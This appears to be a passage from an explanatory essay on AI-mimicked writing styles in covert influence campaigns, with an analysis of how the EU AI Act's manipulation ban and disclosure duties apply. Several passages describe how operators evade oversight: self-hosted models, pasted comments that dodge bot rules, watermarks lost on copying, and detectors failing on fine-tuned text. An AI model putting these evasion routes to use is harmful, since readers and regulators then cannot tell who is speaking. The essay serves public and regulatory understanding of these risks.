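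OpenAI rates campaigns from one to six on the Breakout Scale, based on how far they spread beyond their own accounts. It put the Chinese activity in category one, because the posts stayed on a single platform and most got little or no response. The Russian campaign reached the lower end of category three. Its typical posts had few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Some of those followers may be fake, and OpenAI didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

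OpenAI also sees only the operations that use its own models. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers an earlier case involving someone linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help this person plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the person also asked it to edit status reports on a much larger effort, which OpenAI later noted emphasised Chinese models that operators run themselves. No outside company can read the prompts sent to those models, so a more skilful campaign, perhaps one that does copy individuals, could easily escape notice.

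The company also has its own interests, since it needs data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. It does acknowledge that the campaign drew on concerns Americans already had, and that it found no sign that the posts spread. Outsiders can look for the public posts but can't check the prompts.

Operators' plans are weaker evidence than their actions. In a work report it uploaded to ChatGPT, the data-centre group described building trustworthy personas with everyday lives and testing which topics and formats worked on Facebook. Teams write such reports partly to impress managers or clients, and OpenAI found almost no engagement despite the group's ambitions. The use of a model trained on each target's own writing is even more speculative. Chaudhary and Penn argue that the means for this kind of influence already exist, but none of OpenAI's detailed reports describes anyone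 using them.

One likely reason is that a 20-word comment has little room for a personal style, and a team that has to deliver thousands of comments gains little by studying each reader.

### What is wrong with a false voice

The comments about electricity bills linked to real reporting, so some of their claims may have been true, but they were posted under fake identities. A fake identity matters most when a comment relies on the writer's own experience, as with the fake surrogate mother on r/ChangeMyView.

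Inventing supporters misleads readers in a way that using a pseudonym does not. *The Federalist Papers* appeared under the name "Publius", which concealed who wrote them but gave readers no false evidence about the Constitution. If the essays had instead appeared under the names of a dozen invented farmers who all favoured the Constitution, they would have misled readers about who supported it.

Invented farmers also make readers overcount independent reports. Suppose people on Nadia's forum think evening opening is equally likely to be popular or unpopular. Three members then report that their friends would use it. If each report is twice as likely when evening opening would be popular, and the members are independent, the odds that it would be popular rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. If one honest member wrote all three reports, the odds should be only 2 to 1, or 67%. If a campaigner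 wrote them and would have done so regardless of demand, the probability should stay at 50%.

Style personalisation may do the most damage in covert influence campaigns. Ten fake accounts that all write like ChatGPT might make people suspicious, but giving each account its own consistent writing habits would make them look like ten different people. Exposing the accounts can cause further harm, because opponents can then dismiss real people as bots.

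Impersonation also harms the person copied, since Tom may doubt Margaret Okafor's next genuine letter. Some imitation without permission is still acceptable, because parody depends on it and novelists learn by it. Consent matters most when readers will think she wrote the text, or when the imitator learned her style from private letters.

The objection to mirroring is that it bypasses judgement. If Tom supports the library because a message left out capitals as he does, rather than because it gave him a good reason, he hasn't thought about the library. The evidence that mirroring changes opinions is weak, so it may rarely work. But trying to bypass someone's judgement is disrespectful even when it fails, as is telling a lie that nobody believes.

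One way to judge a technique is to imagine explaining it to the reader. Nadia could tell Tom "I kept this short because I know you hate long emails", and he would probably be grateful. The people running a covert campaign would hesitate to write "we read 200 of your posts and copied your style so that you'd trust us". The test is only a guide, because even a sincere compliment loses some of its charm when the speaker gives the reason for it.

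### Isn't this just rhetoric?

Defenders of personalised messages can reply that good speakers have always adapted to their audience. Doctors avoid jargon with patients, and politicians speak differently to farmers and bankers. Nobody would call Nadia manipulative for dropping her exclamation marks when she writes to Tom. Ghostwriting is just as old. Lysias, who wrote courtroom speeches in ancient Athens, was famous for making each speech suit the client who had to deliver it.

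This is a convincing defence of adapting style. It also covers using a model as a ghostwriter, since Lysias's clients chose their speeches and answered for them in court. It doesn't justify impersonating Okafor, who hasn't agreed to it, or inventing a resident, who can't answer for anything.

The comparison with public speaking also gets weaker when each message is private. A reporter can compare what a politician told farmers with what the same politician told bankers. If a model sends a different message to each of 100,000 voters, hardly anyone sees more than one, so contradictory promises are harder to catch. This is mainly a problem when the content is tailored, and rewording one public promise in different styles would be much less worrying.

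A person who writes in a way that suits Tom has usually paid him some attention. With a model, a sender can fake that sign of attention for everyone on a mailing list. This does Tom little harm if he merely finds the message easy to read, but more if he concludes from the style that the sender knows him or shares his background.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright, including some kinds of manipulation. The main ban applies only when all of these conditions hold:

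1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system that employs subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

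Impersonation easily meets the first condition. If the fake Okafor persuades Tom to email the council, he may have made a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made, but a later closing time seems unlikely to cause significant harm. If she persuades him to send his savings to a stranger, the ban very probably applies. According to the Act's preamble, the culprit need not have intended the harm, and ordinary, lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

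Mirroring is harder to fit under these rules. Tom can see every word, so the technique isn't obviously subliminal, and if Nadia signs with her own name, she hasn't lied about who is writing. An authority could argue that a campaign was purposefully manipulative, especially if its internal plans described mirroring as a way to weaken people's judgement. The authority would then have to show that mirroring could materially distort behaviour, and experiments so far provide little evidence of this.

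It is also unclear when political persuasion causes significant harm, because the Act doesn't define the term. Tricking someone into voting against their own interests might qualify, and so might misleading enough people to swing an election. But it would be hard to bring a case over a shift of a few points in opinion on one issue.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies only if the system distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the technique doesn't have to be hidden or deceptive. A chatbot that adopted a grandchild's style to get money out of a confused pensioner could break both bans.

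These bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (FEDIL, *AI Act update*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the ban on manipulation unchanged and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

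### The duties to disclose

Most covert persuasion will fall outside the ban, so the disclosure duties in Article 50 matter more in practice. These duties differ for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally, and the same person or organisation can be both.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies | Main exception |
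|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Provider | The system interacts directly with people | It is obvious |
| Mark the output so that software can recognise it | Provider | The system generates or alters text, images, audio or video | Standard editing, or no substantial change |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | The system uses biometric data | Lawful use against crime |
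| Label deep fakes | Deployer | Realistic images, audio or video that could pass as authentic | A lighter duty for evident art or satire |
| Label published text | Deployer | AI text that informs the public on a matter of public interest | Human review, plus someone with editorial responsibility |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

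Under the guidelines, the exception to the first duty applies only when there is almost no doubt that the person is dealing with AI. Writing patterns and advanced personalisation can affect this, so a chatbot that has learned to write like Tom's friends is less likely to qualify than one that sounds like a machine. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". A clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough. Riskier uses, such as AI companions, may need reminders, and any system must disclose that it is AI when someone asks.

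The second duty is unusual because it mentions style. Correcting grammar or lightly polishing a text needs no mark, but the European Commission treats a material change to a text's "meaning, style or intent" as more than standard editing. Elsewhere it gives the example of rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning together, so it isn't entirely clear whether a change of style alone is enough to require a mark. The more natural reading is that it is, so a tool that rewrote Nadia's finished email in Tom's style would have to mark the result.

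Marking a short text is difficult. One technique the guidelines mention is hiding information in the file, but this information usually disappears when someone pastes the words into an email. A text watermark avoids this problem by slightly favouring certain words, in a pattern that software can detect. But a 30-word message contains few word choices, and those same choices make the message sound like Nadia.

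Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendment gave providers with systems already on the market four more months to add marks, and that period ended on 2 December. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

### Applying the rules

#### Nadia's ghostwriter

When Nadia uses a model to write to Tom in her own style, she has no obligations under the EU AI Act, because someone using AI for personal, non-professional reasons isn't a deployer. The company that runs the model still has to mark its output as AI-generated, but Tom has no right under the Act to be told that Nadia had help.

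Little would change if she wrote to him as a library employee, because private correspondence doesn't count as published text even when it is professional. An article on the library's website about the council's decision would need a label unless someone held editorial responsibility for it and someone with relevant knowledge had checked its substance, including the facts, and not just its spelling.

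The answer also depends on who sends the message. If Nadia reads the draft and emails it herself, a person is writing to Tom. If she tells an AI agent to contact forty neighbours and handle their replies, the European Commission expects the agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

#### A campaign that mirrors voters

Suppose a political party collects people's public posts and sends each voter an email in that voter's own style. The duty to label published text probably doesn't apply, because only one person receives each version. If a chatbot writes to voters and answers them, it has to disclose that it is an AI, but not that it is copying their style. If staff properly review the messages and send them as their own, they don't even have to disclose that an AI wrote them.

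Reading someone's posts also does not trigger the duty on emotion recognition, which concerns biometric data. A chatbot that judged voters' moods from their heart rates, like the one Wei and colleagues tested, could trigger it.

The party might also become a provider. Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies an existing system, for example by training it on new data, and then puts it into service under their own name has a provider's duties. A party that fine-tuned a model on voters' posts and put it into service under its own name would then itself be responsible for marking the output.

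Other laws protect these voters better than the AI Act does. Their posts and any style profile drawn from them are personal data, so the party needs a lawful basis for using either. An EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, also restricts the use of personal data to target political ads online. In general, campaigns may use only data that people have provided themselves, with explicit consent to this use, and can't profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions. A party that had quietly collected posts from a forum would struggle to meet those conditions.

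#### A fake post in a politician's style

Suppose someone publishes a statement in the mayor's style, under the mayor's name, announcing that the library will close. This isn't a deep fake under the Act, because the definition covers images, audio and video but not text. An AI-made image showing the same statement on the mayor's official page might be one, although it would deceive people in much the same way.

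If the author is acting in a professional capacity, the duty to label published text applies, since a library closure is a matter of public interest. The exception for human review wouldn't help the author, because anyone who checked the facts would find that the mayor never made the statement. But the label would only disclose that AI wrote the text. Mayors use AI too, so readers could see the label and still believe the mayor had approved the statement.

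The Act probably doesn't require a label if the author is a private citizen with a grudge. The Commission seems to have changed its position on this. According to Conventus Law, a draft of the guidelines denied the personal-use exclusion to someone who shared a deep fake of a local mayor to criticise policy. The final version lists deep fakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity among the excluded uses. National laws on fraud, defamation or the use of someone's name may still apply, and they deal more directly with what the author did wrong.

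#### An undisclosed forum account

The European Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems that must be identified as AI. This therefore covers an account that automatically reads a forum and answers its members. The exclusion for personal use doesn't apply to whoever built the account, because it covers deployers and not providers. However, the definition of a provider refers to someone who puts a system into service under their own name, which fits a company better than an operator who is hiding.

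Operators can hide their use of AI more easily if a person posts the text. If someone copies comments from ChatGPT and pastes them into a forum, the AI isn't interacting directly with the members, so the duty to identify a bot doesn't apply. The comments by the Chinese groups that OpenAI described might have escaped that duty in this way if they had been aimed at Europe. The duty to label published text could still apply. For example, the Russian operators ran a German-language Telegram channel that attacked Ukraine and the German government. New posts of that kind would need a label, since they express opinions on matters of public interest and nobody takes public responsibility for them.

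The duty covers operators outside the EU who direct their text at people inside it, but authorities can't easily fine an operator they haven't identified. An unpaid enthusiast who runs ten false identities by hand may have no duty to label anything. The Act also excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a repeat of the Zurich experiment might be exempt too, though it would still be subject to the usual standards of research ethics.

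The forum isn't a deployer if it only carries other people's text. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't require them to. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, requires the very largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, which can include risks from AI text.

### Who owns a way of writing?

EU law has no general right protecting a writing style as such. Copyright protects what Okafor wrote in a particular letter, provided it is original enough, but anyone may use the writing habits behind it. A clumsy imitation that repeats whole sentences, as Gemini's imitations of Amazon reviewers did, is therefore more likely to infringe copyright than a good one that captures the style in new words.

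Authors have a better chance of challenging how a model learned their style. Training involves copying their books, and Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that cheap imitations are relevant to whether that copying is fair use under American law, because courts consider the effect on the market for the original. Winning such a case would give an author some control over the use of her books, but not ownership of stylistic traits such as short sentences or dry humour.

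A person's face and voice have clearer protection than their writing style. The European Commission reminds people who make deep fakes that they may have to respect personality rights over images and voices, but it doesn't mention writing. Someone could fairly ask why a fake recording of Okafor should be treated more strictly than a fake letter that deceives Tom just as well.

But a right to a writing style would be hard to define. Thousands of people write in lower case and sign off with "cheers", and none of them should be able to stop the others from doing so. Politicians could also use such a right to suppress parody. Okafor would benefit more from rules against using her name to deceive people, and from control over her private letters and any profile made from them.

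### What platforms and labels can do

The developer policy of X, where both Chinese groups posted, has long required anyone who runs an automated account through its programming interface to make clear what the account is and who is responsible for it. This resembles the Commission's expectations for AI agents, but it applies to automation whether or not AI is involved, so a simple program that posts the weather has to identify itself on X even if it falls outside the AI Act. A person who pastes in comments from ChatGPT isn't running a bot under either set of rules. The r/ChangeMyView ban on undisclosed AI comments is stricter than both because it also covers that person.

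All such rules depend on someone noticing a breach. Detecting AI-written text is unreliable. GPTZero, one of the detectors that Chakrabarty and colleagues tried, missed every passage by their fine-tuned models. How accounts behave can be more revealing. X appears to have suspended a group of fake accounts linked to the tariffs campaign before OpenAI reported on them. The accounts had all appeared in late 2025, had few or no followers, and had posted very little. An operator could avoid those signs, but only by spending time on each account, which makes a large campaign more expensive.

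Labels probably won't stop AI from persuading people, since GPT-4 persuaded participants in Salvi and colleagues' debate study even though most of them recognised it as an AI. This is no reason to think labels have failed, because a good argument is just as good when a machine wrote it.

Labels are more useful for showing who is speaking. A labelled bot on Nadia's forum can still make a good case for longer opening hours, but nobody will count it as another neighbour. People who don't want to discuss their lives with a machine can stop replying. But covert campaigns won't label their messages, and readers who get used to seeing labels from honest senders may trust unlabelled text more than they should.

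A label with only the words "AI-generated" also doesn't distinguish a public notice that Nadia wrote with AI help from a forged statement by the mayor. The Commission warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often. Tom would learn more from a line naming the person responsible for a message and stating whether they had used his own posts to write it.
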